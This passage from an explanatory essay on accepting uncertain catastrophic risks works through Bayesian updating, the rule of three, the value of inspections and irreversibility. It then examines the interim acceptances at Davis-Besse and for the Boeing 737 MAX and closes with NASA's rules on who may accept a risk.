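with both integrals running from *a* to *b*. The last column of the table gives the chance, judged at the start, that a catastrophe happens before the quiet period is complete.

| Quiet period | Mean yearly rate | Expected loss per year | Chance of a catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0087 | 8.7 units | – |
| 1 month | 0.0087 | 8.7 units | 0.07% |
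| 1 year | 0.0083 | 8.3 units | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 0.0059 | 5.9 units | 7% |
| 50 years | 0.0021 | 2.1 units | 19% |
| 118 years | 0.0010 | 1.0 unit | 26% |

One quiet month lowers the mean by only about 0.3%, too little to show in the table. A facility at the dangerous end of the range, with a one in ten chance of catastrophe each year, still gets through a month safely more than 99% of the time. A safe facility almost always does too, so a quiet month hardly helps to tell them apart. Ten years is a better test, but a facility at the dangerous end would still get through ten years safely more than a third of the time.

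The mean reaches break-even after about 118 quiet years, but that figure depends on the starting weights. If the owner spreads them evenly on an ordinary scale instead, it takes about 1,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the rate never changes, so a new plant's record would be an unsafe guide to the same plant once its pipes have aged.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a way of reading a clean record that needs no starting weights. Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution:

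upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about one in 500.

The approximation is good enough for most purposes. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of outcomes are acceptable, the rule requires 300 runs without a failure. A table in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, which uses a slightly different method, gives 297.

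If each year at the facility counts as one trial, 30 quiet years give an upper limit of one in ten. The analysts had already set the top of their range at one in ten, so three decades of safe operation would add nothing to their estimate. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 quiet years. A hundred plants could produce that record in 30 years, provided that they are alike and fail independently.

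The upper limit means that if the true probability were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true probability is lower. This is partly why the rule requires 3,000 years when the earlier calculation required 118. The earlier calculation began with 60% of the weight below break-even and needed only the average to fall far enough.

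The value of a clean record also depends on how hard people looked for problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Nobody at the facility would overlook a catastrophe, but people can easily overlook the stuck valves and small leaks that might come before one, so a year with no reported faults is better evidence if inspectors were looking for them.

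Engineers who assess robots and driverless cars have the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that safety-critical systems fail catastrophically so rarely that assessors will collect only evidence of safe operation, which can make them overconfident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) raises another problem for road tests of autonomous vehicles, which is that a complete set of starting weights is hard to justify. Both papers use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then calculate with the most pessimistic weights consistent with those beliefs.

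Suppose the owner can defend only two claims: the yearly rate has a 60% chance of being at most one in a thousand, and it is certainly at most one in ten. After 118 quiet years, the most pessimistic weights that fit these claims still give a mean yearly rate of about 0.0027, nearly three times break-even.

### What an inspection teaches

We can learn more from a good week-long inspection than from decades of operation without a catastrophe. Suppose the facility's danger depends on whether it has a particular design flaw. With the flaw, the yearly probability of catastrophe is one in ten, and without it, one in a million. The owner thinks there is an 8.7% chance of the flaw, so the average yearly probability of catastrophe is again 0.0087. An inspection gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the flaw is there.

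| Result | Chance of this result | Average yearly probability afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 87% | 0.0005 | Run |
| Alarm | 13% | 0.064 | Stop |

A clear result cuts the chance of the flaw from 8.7% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls to half a unit a year, leaving an expected gain of half a unit from running the facility. Without the inspection, the owner would stop and gain nothing. A clear result has a probability of 0.87, so the inspection is worth 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.44 units, in the first year. The owner would need 28 quiet years to learn as much from the facility's record.

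The inspection is valuable only because its result can change the decision. If it were right 90% of the time instead of 95%, a clear result would leave the average at 0.00105, just above break-even. The owner would then stop regardless of the result, so the inspection would be worth nothing. A perfect inspection would be worth about 0.91 units in the first year, so the owner should pay no more than that for any information about the flaw that will be useful for only that year.

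An inspection can also settle a disagreement about whether to run the facility. Before the inspection, only people who put the chance of the flaw below about 1% should want to run it. After a clear result, anyone who started below about 16% should want to run it too. A neighbour who began at 15% and an owner who began at 5% could then agree to run it without agreeing on the original odds. But they would have to agree that the inspection is 95% accurate. The best evidence for that would be the inspectors' record on plants where someone already knew whether the flaw was present. Repeating the inspection might not help much, since a method that misses a flaw once may miss it every time.

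If the inspection takes three months, running in the meantime brings 0.25 units of benefit and about 2.3 units of expected loss. The owner should stop and inspect, then restart if the result is clear.

The answer can change if the inspectors need a running plant, for example because the flaw shows up only under pressure. A month of running costs about 0.7 units more than it earns. If the owner plans to run the facility for two years after a clear result, the inspection is worth about 0.9 units over that time. It would then be reasonable to accept the risk for a month to get the information. Two months would cost about 1.35 units, which is more than the information is worth.

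These calculations assume that only the owner reacts to the result. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) considers cases where other people's reactions can cause the failure, as when bad news about a bank starts a run on it. More information can then do harm. Few physical plants are like this, although publicly announcing a flaw could help a saboteur.

### When the decision cannot be undone

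We have assumed so far that the owner can close the facility at any time. Many projects are harder to reverse, because they contaminate a site, release an organism or create something that other people come to depend on. Starting such a project gives up the chance to act on later information.

Suppose the owner has installed the safety system that cuts every probability tenfold. This lowers the average probability to 0.00087, just below break-even. If the flaw is present, the yearly probability of catastrophe is now one in a hundred. The site will be available for ten years, and the inspection will be ready after one year. The table ignores the cost of the safety system.

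| Choice | Expected gain if the plant can close after an alarm | Expected gain if the plant cannot close early |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 7.6 units | 1.7 units |
| Wait a year, and start only after a clear result | 7.5 units | 7.5 units |
| Never start | 0 | 0 |

The owner should start at once if the plant can close, since starting brings a small gain in the first year and doesn't restrict the later decision. If the plant can't close, starting at once is still better than never starting but far worse than waiting, so an owner who compared only "start" and "never start" would miss the best option.

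Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) showed that when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming, even someone with no dislike of risk should put extra value on options that can still change. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. In the example, waiting a year without an inspection would leave the owner with an expected gain of only 1.5 units from the remaining nine years. The other 6 units come from being free to act on the inspection's result.

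Waiting must therefore pass the same test as running. If nobody learns anything new during a year's delay, people lose a year of benefit and gain only the postponement. The same is true of the waiting periods that some AI companies have adopted, unless people use the time to test the model or strengthen its safeguards.

### Whether better information later means more caution now

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information doesn't always favour caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate his condition for a product that people consume now but that may harm them later. Better research will leave people with stronger beliefs, whether reassuring or alarming. That prospect should lead them to consume less now if an extra unit consumed today would do less for future welfare, on average, under those stronger beliefs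 than under today's uncertain ones, and to consume more if it would do more.

Gollier and colleagues studied this with a two-period model. People consume some of a product in each period, and part of what they consume in the first stays in the environment. The damage in the second period is proportional to that remainder plus the second period's consumption. The researchers compared two societies that face the same risk today, one of which expects scientists to report on the damage before the second period.

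The society that expects a report has a reason to relax. It will be able to adjust its later consumption to the true danger, which makes it better off on average and less worried about the future. It also has a reason to hold back, because it will consume heavily after good news and may turn out to be wrong. The second reason prevails only if people are prudent enough, where prudence means saving more when future income becomes riskier. If *v* is the value people put on second-period consumption, then the standard measures are

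risk aversion *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″

and better information reduces consumption now if *P* is greater than 2*A*. For the most common family of value functions, this means that a number called relative risk aversion must be below one. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of it run from 0.1 to 100. For most other value functions, the effect can go either way, depending on the risk.

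They also ran numerical examples in which the damage is equally likely to be high or low. In one, relative risk aversion is 0.5 and a study will move the odds from 50:50 to 70:30. The prospect of the study cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, and consumption falls below 2 if people also cannot remove what they have already released. With relative risk aversion of 2 and no such constraint, better information *raises* present consumption. Adding the constraint pushes consumption down, so the net result depends on how much the study will reveal.

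*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) surveyed this literature and found that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees that better information favours caution. Gollier and Treich concluded that the economic basis for staying flexible under uncertainty is weak once these other effects are included.

Whether a promised study justifies more or less caution by the facility's owner therefore depends on the type of harm. If the harm builds up slowly and the owner can cut back later, the study may justify running the facility a little more today. If the harm is a single irreversible event, the reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry applies and the owner should keep the option to stop.

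### Dangers that are already on their way

Some catastrophes begin long before anyone notices. An ice sheet, for example, may become bound to melt decades before the melting is obvious. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model such cases with a quantity, such as the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, that triggers a catastrophe if it exceeds an unknown threshold. Nobody observes the trigger, and the catastrophe follows after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare the situation to that of a skater on thin ice, who may still turn back after the first crack.

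They call the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened, the "legacy of the past". Suppose the owner raises the facility's output to an untried level, and there is a chance *q* that this starts a hidden fault. If the delay before the catastrophe averages *d* years and follows the usual exponential pattern, then after *t* quiet years

legacy = *q*e^(−*t*/*d*) / (1 − *q* + *q*e^(−*t*/*d*))

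With *q* at 10% and an average delay of ten years, the legacy is still 9.9% after a month with no visible harm, 9.1% after a year and 3.9% after ten years. If the delay averaged only a month, one year with no visible harm would almost eliminate it. So a review soon after a change reveals little unless the harm would show quickly.

The timing of past increases matters as well as their size. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, describe two histories that end at the same level of exposure. In the first, exposure rose early and then stayed flat, so survival since then is good evidence that the threshold is above the current level. In the second, most of the rise was recent, so survival is almost no evidence of this. With the figures above, a facility that raised its output ten years ago has a legacy of 3.9%, compared with 9.9% for one that raised it last month.

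A period without incidents at one level also gives little evidence about the next level. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models a danger that comes from running reserves too low, and people learn more about the threshold only when reserves reach a new minimum. Similarly, the facility's owner would learn little about the risk at full output from ten years without incidents at half output.

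Liski and Salanié find that the best response to a catastrophe that may already be under way depends on whether cutting back would reduce the damage. If it would, a large legacy is a reason to cut back sharply, wait, and then resume as time passes without a catastrophe. In their example of a pandemic, a strict early lockdown limits the damage if the health system is about to collapse, and infections may rise again later. If cutting back would not reduce the damage, a large legacy is a reason to carry on and enjoy the benefits while they last.

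This fatalistic conclusion follows from the model, but a facility's owner could easily misuse it. It holds only if nothing the owner does now can make the catastrophe less harmful, and people can usually reduce the harm, for example by moving residents away or removing part of the stock. An owner who profits from running the facility also has a motive to believe it is too late to help.

Another problem arises when the people in charge keep changing. In Guillouet and Martimort's *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (2026), each new official starts with the same fixed belief about whether the threshold has already been crossed, and ignores the evidence from survival so far. Officials who are too ready to believe it has been crossed see less point in restraint and act too aggressively. A temporary cap on early activity then does better under broad conditions, partly because a slower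 build-up leaves more time to learn from survival. If officials are too confident that the threshold still lies ahead, they may be too cautious, and a minimum level of activity can do better than a cap. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that institutions with a longer memory have less need of these blunt rules. At the facility, this is a reason to give each reviewer the full history of past reviews along with the current estimate.

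### Introducing a risky technology gradually

Economists have applied similar reasoning to how fast to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology, such as generative AI, that can spread through every sector of the economy. The technology may have disastrous uses, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to switch back to their old technology.

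In the main example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage in each sector would be between one and five times the sector's output. The probability of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, reaching about 8% after 20 years. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then slowly in the others. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

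In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices less. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may speed up learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. The case for such a trial is stronger when people can still withdraw and can discover the harms only through use, because they would learn little from a long wait.

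*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Wider use of a technology reveals some of its dangers, and time reveals others. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it cannot scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it may also gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap stops the firm from going faster but lets it go slower. A firm that goes slower may have learned something worrying or be waiting for news, and society should welcome its caution because the firm is keener on the technology than society is. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm learns. When the technology has a finite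 number of levels, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator will always have reason to keep to later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), showed that without a hard limit the worst case can be unboundedly bad.

The regulator still has to calculate the right cap from its own beliefs, which the proof does not supply. A cap on scale helps only if the danger grows with scale. At a laboratory working with a contagious pathogen, for example, the limit would have to apply to the number of risky experiments.

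### Conditions for an interim acceptance

Accepting a risk temporarily can be sound if doing so produces information worth more than the risk it adds. For the facility, whose average risk is above break-even, this means that temporary acceptance should meet five conditions.

1. The acceptance names a test and the date on which its result is due.
2. It states in advance which result would stop the activity.
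3. It expires automatically.
4. It caps total exposure, including all renewals.
5. At the review, people can still prevent the harm.

The owner needs a test other than waiting for an accident, because a month without an accident changes the estimate by only 0.3%. The test also has to be accurate enough to affect the decision, and the inspection that is right 90% of the time is not. Writing down beforehand which result would stop the activity makes it harder for an owner who has grown used to the benefits to explain away an alarm. If nobody can think of such a result, the owner is accepting the risk indefinitely and should justify that.

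Automatic expiry limits the loss when a test runs late. If the acceptance continues until someone withdraws it, each month of delay adds about 0.7 units more expected loss than benefit. If the acceptance lapses, the facility stops, which loses less than a tenth of a unit a month and gives the owner a reason to finish the test on time.

The cap is necessary because renewals add up even when each one seems small. It should be based on the value of the information. In the example where the inspectors need a running plant, the result is worth about 0.9 units and each month of running loses about 0.7, so one month in total is justified but two are not. An owner who is offered a second month should also count the loss from the first, because the combined loss may exceed the value of the result.

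The last condition determines how long the review interval can be. Suppose a crack in a tank takes two years to grow from detectable to large enough to burst the tank, and each inspection has an 80% chance of finding it. Inspecting every two years gives inspectors one chance to find the crack, and they miss it 20% of the time. Inspecting every six months gives them four chances, and if the inspections are independent, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. If an undetectable crack could burst the tank within a week, neither schedule would help much. Frequent review also wouldn't help much with a hidden fault that nobody can reverse once it has started.

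An acceptance that met all five conditions might let the facility run for 30 days while inspectors carried out a pressure test. It would end on the thirtieth day even if they had not finished, and the facility would restart only after a clear result. Any alarm would shut the facility immediately, and nobody could grant a second 30 days without showing what new information the extra time would provide.

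## Two interim acceptances that went wrong, at Davis-Besse and with the Boeing 737 MAX

In late 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run for seven weeks past the deadline the NRC had requested for a safety inspection. In late 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines keep flying the Boeing 737 MAX after a fatal crash, while Boeing worked on a fix. Both decisions were interim acceptances. The reactor turned out to have a hole in its lid, and a second 737 MAX crashed.

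Because these decisions went wrong, investigators published estimates and emails that usually stay private. These records show in detail how officials handled an uncertain risk. But we chose the two cases because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often interim acceptances end badly.

### The request to keep Davis-Besse running

At Davis-Besse, water under high pressure cools the reactor core inside a steel vessel. The vessel's lid was about six inches thick, with a thin stainless-steel lining, and 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through it. In spring 2001, the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles there. Cracks in that direction can make a nozzle snap off, which lets the cooling water escape. If the emergency systems then fail, the core can melt.

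In August, the NRC asked the owners of Oconee and similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting meant shutting down, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March 2002.

Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later investigated. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), NRC staff knew that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and that three had the dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that leaks were likely. The plant's operating rules allowed no leak at all from this part of the reactor. GAO found that officials nevertheless thought they needed direct proof of a leak to enforce the rule, and they could get that proof only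 by shutting the reactor down. They drafted a shutdown order on the broader ground that a hazardous condition might exist. (The NRC later denied that weak legal grounds had stopped it from issuing the order.)

The decisive meeting took place on 28 November. Three professors of nuclear engineering, whom GAO hired as consultants, reconstructed it from interviews. Brian Sheron, the NRC manager who called the meeting, asked the staff whether they could accept running the reactor until 16 February. Three people objected. Sheron then asked whether anyone thought the reactor was unsafe to run until then. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted the delay.

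Changing the question from whether staff could accept the risk to whether they thought the reactor unsafe reversed the default. Instead of having to stop unless staff were satisfied that it was safe, the reactor could run unless they were satisfied that it was dangerous. When an estimate is very wide, the same person can honestly answer no to both questions.

The NRC had also weakened its position by choosing the original deadline arbitrarily. Sheron told the consultants that the deadline could just as easily have been the end of February or March. When FirstEnergy asked for more time, officials had no calculation to explain why the reactor should shut down on 31 December.

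### What FirstEnergy offered in return

FirstEnergy agreed to bring its shutdown forward from 31 March to 16 February and inspect the nozzles then. Until that date it would also:

- lower the temperature of the water leaving the core from 605°F to 598°F, to slow the growth of cracks
- postpone maintenance on the emergency pumps, so that they would be available in an accident
- assign an operator to switch over the emergency cooling by hand.

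The company claimed that each of these three measures would cut the risk of core damage from a cracked nozzle by 16% or 17%. If all the claims were right and the effects were independent, the measures together would cut it by about 42%.

There were good reasons to doubt the claims. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a hostile report from July 2002 that quotes many internal NRC documents, includes a staff calculation that the lower temperature would, over two months, reduce a crack's growth by less than two degrees of the 360 around a nozzle. One NRC official described the company's measures to GAO as "window dressing". Staff thought a dedicated operator would help, but after approving the delay they learned that this person would also have other duties.

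### Comparing the range with the limit

On 30 November, NRC staff briefed the commissioners' assistants. According to a slide quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, the staff estimated that the nozzles increased the frequency of core damage by between 1.1 and 130 in a million per reactor-year, before allowing for FirstEnergy's measures. The plant's normal frequency was 66 in a million, so the nozzles added less than 2% to the risk at the bottom of the range and roughly tripled it at the top.

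The NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, so staff used its guidance on licence changes. Under that guidance, the NRC would generally consider a change that raised the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year. It would ask for more analysis if the increase was between one in a million and one in 100,000, and would generally refuse anything higher. The staff's estimate of the increase ranged from just over one in a million to 13 in 100,000, which is 13 times the upper limit. If the probability were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the mean would be about 2.7 in 100,000, nearly three times the limit.

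The staff knew that the range extended past the limit. In NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review*, they wrote that the possible values ran from acceptable, with more attention from management, to a level the agency would not normally permit. They believed that the true value lay between these extremes, and judged that they had enough information to justify letting the plant run until 16 February. But a value between the extremes could still have been over the limit, so this belief could not justify the decision.

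The staff also had a single estimate. They multiplied the yearly chance that a nozzle would fail, 1 in 50, by the chance that the failure would damage the core, 1 in 370, to get 5.4 in 100,000 per year. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the delay added about a 7 in a million chance of core damage, which the staff rounded down to 5 in a million.

| Estimate | Increase per year | Added over seven weeks |
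|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 1.1 in a million | 0.14 in a million |
| Single estimate, before rounding | 54 in a million | 7 in a million |
| Top of the range | 130 in a million | 17 in a million |

### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO compared the NRC's own estimate of 54 in a million per year with the limit of ten in a million per year and concluded that the risk was too high. Its consultants also complained that the NRC's staff had not analysed the uncertainty in the estimate, which they thought would have been so large that the figure was of questionable value.

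How the NRC arrived at the one in 50 figure supports the consultants. An NRC analyst started with about one in 29 and reduced it to "reflect best estimate", the fullest explanation the agency could give GAO in 2004. Without that reduction and the later rounding, the seven-week figure would have been 12 in a million. But the staff's estimate of how often a nozzle would fail was still about eight times FirstEnergy's, so they were not simply repeating the company's numbers.

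In its reply, the NRC (2004) called the yearly figure an intermediate step, because nobody had considered running the reactor for a year. Seven weeks of operation added only about five in a million to that year's risk, below the limit of ten in a million. The NRC argued that ignoring the length of the delay would make seven weeks look as dangerous as a whole year. The consultants called this reading of the guidance unusual, because the limit applied to the yearly rate. GAO found no record that staff had used this reading in 2001.

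The NRC is right that a shorter delay carries less risk, but it compared seven weeks' risk with a limit meant for a whole year, which makes any short acceptance look safer than it is. Even scaled to seven weeks, the top of the staff's range is 17 in a million, which is above the limit. It would have fallen just below the limit only if FirstEnergy's three measures had achieved everything the company claimed.

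### What the inspection found

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February without incident. In March, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles, much as NRC staff had predicted. They also found a cavity in the lid the size of a pineapple. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the cracks and eaten through the thick steel. Only the lining, less than a third of an inch thick, was holding back the water. It had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

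In 2004, the NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid would have held for another two to 13 months. If FirstEnergy had run the reactor until 31 March, as it first proposed, it would have shut down about two weeks before the low end of that range. The shutdown and repairs took two years and cost about $640 million.

The staff overlooked or underestimated the risk of corrosion. Their calculation covered only cracks that could make a nozzle snap off, and they assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder. There was evidence against this assumption. French plants had already dealt with corrosion from such leaks, and an internal NRC memo from 1994 said that a leak could corrode the lid, though it suggested the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. At Davis-Besse, workers had cleaned boric acid from the air coolers 28 times between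 late 1998 and May 2001, and a photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

The NRC replied that it relied on FirstEnergy for accurate information and had understood that the company tried to clean the lid. It also pointed out that none of the six similar reactors with leaking nozzles had corroded in this way. The uncertainty analysis GAO wanted might have widened the estimate for cracks, but would not have revealed the corrosion unless somebody had questioned the model itself.

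### What the seven weeks were for

The delay had a firm end date, and the reactor shut down on that date. But the seven weeks of operation gave the NRC no useful information, because inspectors could not examine the nozzles while the reactor was running. The borrowed guidance required a way to monitor the risk, but the NRC later said this requirement was not relevant to a decision covering such a short period.

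The delay kept the plant generating electricity and allowed a more convenient shutdown. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records to settle the matter. The consultants found no cost-benefit analysis, so officials had no break-even probability to compare with their range of estimates.

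It is also hard to say who accepted the risk. The consultants identified Sheron as the key decision-maker, but only after interviews two years later. An order to stop the reactor needed a senior official's signature, but no clear rule specified who could let it run. GAO found no record of the meeting where the NRC made the decision, and the agency did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until a year later. In September 2001, staff had thought the plant failed four of the guidance's five safety principles, but the NRC's written assessment found that the plant had met four and that the fifth, on monitoring, did not apply.

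### The forecast for the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

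The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In early November, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive that reminded pilots what to do if the aircraft's controls pushed the nose down unexpectedly, but did not mention MCAS. By then the agency had decided that the permanent solution was to redesign the software.

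The FAA next estimated the danger with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. In outline, it multiplies the number of times a fault is likely to occur across a fleet by the chance that the fault causes a crash and by the number of people a crash would kill. In the analysis, dated 3 December, the FAA assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly over a fleet lifetime of about 30 years, and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Even so, it forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody fixed the software.

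The House committee describes this as one fatal crash every two years. That is a fair average over the fleet's lifetime, but it overstates the forecast for the next few months, when only a few hundred aircraft would be flying. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. About 350 aircraft flying for eight months would fly roughly 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that time was about one in 40.

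This helps to explain why officials thought the aircraft could keep flying. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, said the agency used the analysis to help decide how quickly to require a fix, FlightGlobal reported. Boeing said that an FAA review board had considered the directive and the company's guidance sufficient in the meantime, and that Boeing's own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's.

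### One crew in a hundred

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about crews. If one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, the same calculation would give 150 crashes over the fleet's lifetime and about a one in five chance of a crash before July.

Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react to this kind of fault within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

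The FAA did know about the Lion Air crash. By then, about 240 aircraft were in service, and none had flown for more than 17 months, so the fleet had completed at most 340 aircraft-years. One crash in that time is nearly 30 times the rate the FAA had forecast, though a single crash is weak evidence of a rate. The directive was a reminder to pilots and did not name the system at fault. It may well have helped, but the decision to keep the aircraft flying relied on it having removed almost all of the danger.

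Officials could have tested this by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator. If one crew in ten made a fatal mistake, a trial with 30 crews would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. Confirming a failure rate as low as one in 100 would take about 300 crews without a single failure. The FAA would have learned more from either trial than from waiting to see whether another aircraft crashed.

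### The months before the second crash

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after another TARAM analysis.

Boeing's engineers could have worked on the software rewrite just as well with the fleet grounded. The new information that arrived during the interim period came from paperwork rather than flights. On 17 December, Boeing told the FAA that its safety assessment had not analysed what would happen if a sensor sent false readings to MCAS. Engineers had also not repeated the assessment after changing its design. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA agreed after a review early in 2019. The House committee does not mention officials agreeing in advance on any finding that would lead them to ground the aircraft.

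The FAA also did not cap the total exposure. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, increasing the fleet by about 60%. July 2019 seems to have been an estimate of when Boeing would finish, with no provision for grounding the aircraft if Boeing was late.

The analysis, as the committee describes it, gave a single forecast without a range, so officials had no upper end to consider. We also don't know who accepted the risk, although Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, defended the decision to keep flying. Staff presented the analysis to the review board, part of the FAA's Seattle office, on 11 December. The committee's chair later asked the FAA who else had known about the analysis. The agency would not say, and replied only that the staff who prepared it had answered the committee's questions.

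### Hindsight and the missing successes

GAO did not necessarily fault the NRC's decision on Davis-Besse, partly because the agency had limited information and no accident happened during the delay. The lack of an accident should carry almost no weight, because even by the staff's highest risk estimate, the reactor had a better than 99.99% chance of getting through the seven weeks without core damage.

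The cavity can lead us to blame the delay for too much of the damage. The NRC pointed out that inspectors would have found the same corrosion if the reactor had shut down on 31 December. The acid had been damaging the lid for at least four years, and the delay added only seven weeks.

It is fairer to judge each decision by what officials knew than by how it turned out. At Davis-Besse, the upper end of their risk estimate exceeded their own limit, some of them thought the safeguards were worthless, and a delay would teach them nothing. These were good reasons to insist on the December date even if the lid had been sound. The 737 MAX decision is harder to judge. Someone who trusted the FAA's figure for crews might have accepted a one in 40 chance of a crash to avoid grounding hundreds of aircraft. But the FAA had little basis for trusting that figure and could have tested it in a simulator.

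Nobody seems to have published a count of how often interim acceptances end without harm. NRC officials told GAO that the agency used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, but that is not a count of interim acceptances or their results. During the Davis-Besse episode, the NRC also let another reactor, D.C. Cook 2, run past the December deadline until mid-January, a decision GAO mentions only in a footnote.

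Even a complete count would reveal little about the worst accidents. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 acceptances without core damage to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 leads to it. At 1,500 acceptances a year, that would take 200 years.

Regulators could learn faster by tracking smaller failures. For each interim acceptance, they could record the risk estimate, the promised safeguards and the end date, then check how often inspectors found worse damage than expected or a fix arrived late. In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that changes to MCAS might take about six weeks. By that estimate, the fix was two months late when the second aircraft crashed.

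## Who may accept the risk and when it must go to a higher authority

Investigators struggled to establish who had accepted the risk at Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX. Many organisations try to prevent this by naming a risk acceptor in advance, who has authority to accept a risk and answers for it. They also limit how much risk each person may accept, and anything larger has to go to someone more senior. These limits are hard to apply when the risk estimate spans a wide range, because the low end may fall within a manager's authority while the high end requires a decision by the board.

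### One accountable person at NASA

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (NPR 8000.4C, 2022) makes a single named person accountable for each decision to accept a risk. A committee can discuss the risk but can't accept it. For a spacecraft, that person is usually the project manager, and for the buildings and staff at a NASA centre it is the centre's director. Managers can delegate the analysis but remain accountable for the decision.

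To accept a risk to safety, the manager has to show that NASA has done everything practical to reduce it. The manager then signs a form that sets out the technical case, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for going ahead. Specialists in engineering, safety and health, known as technical authorities, sign as well. They work independently of the project and have to judge three things:

- whether the technical case is sound
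- whether the manager has the authority to accept this risk
- whether the risk is acceptable, given NASA's priorities.

A technical authority who disagrees on any of these must refer the decision to the next level up. Even if they all agree, the manager reports the acceptance to that level so that someone can track the total risk. Ten separate risks of one in 100,000 add up to about one in 10,000, which may be more than the manager could have accepted as a single risk.

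NASA applies the same procedure to decisions that implicitly accept a risk, such as waiving a safety requirement or cancelling a promised test. Delaying the inspection at Davis-Besse was a decision of this kind.

If a risk could hurt people, such as astronauts or pilots, their official spokesperson must formally consent on their behalf, and so must their supervisors. The Administrator, who heads NASA, consents for the general public.

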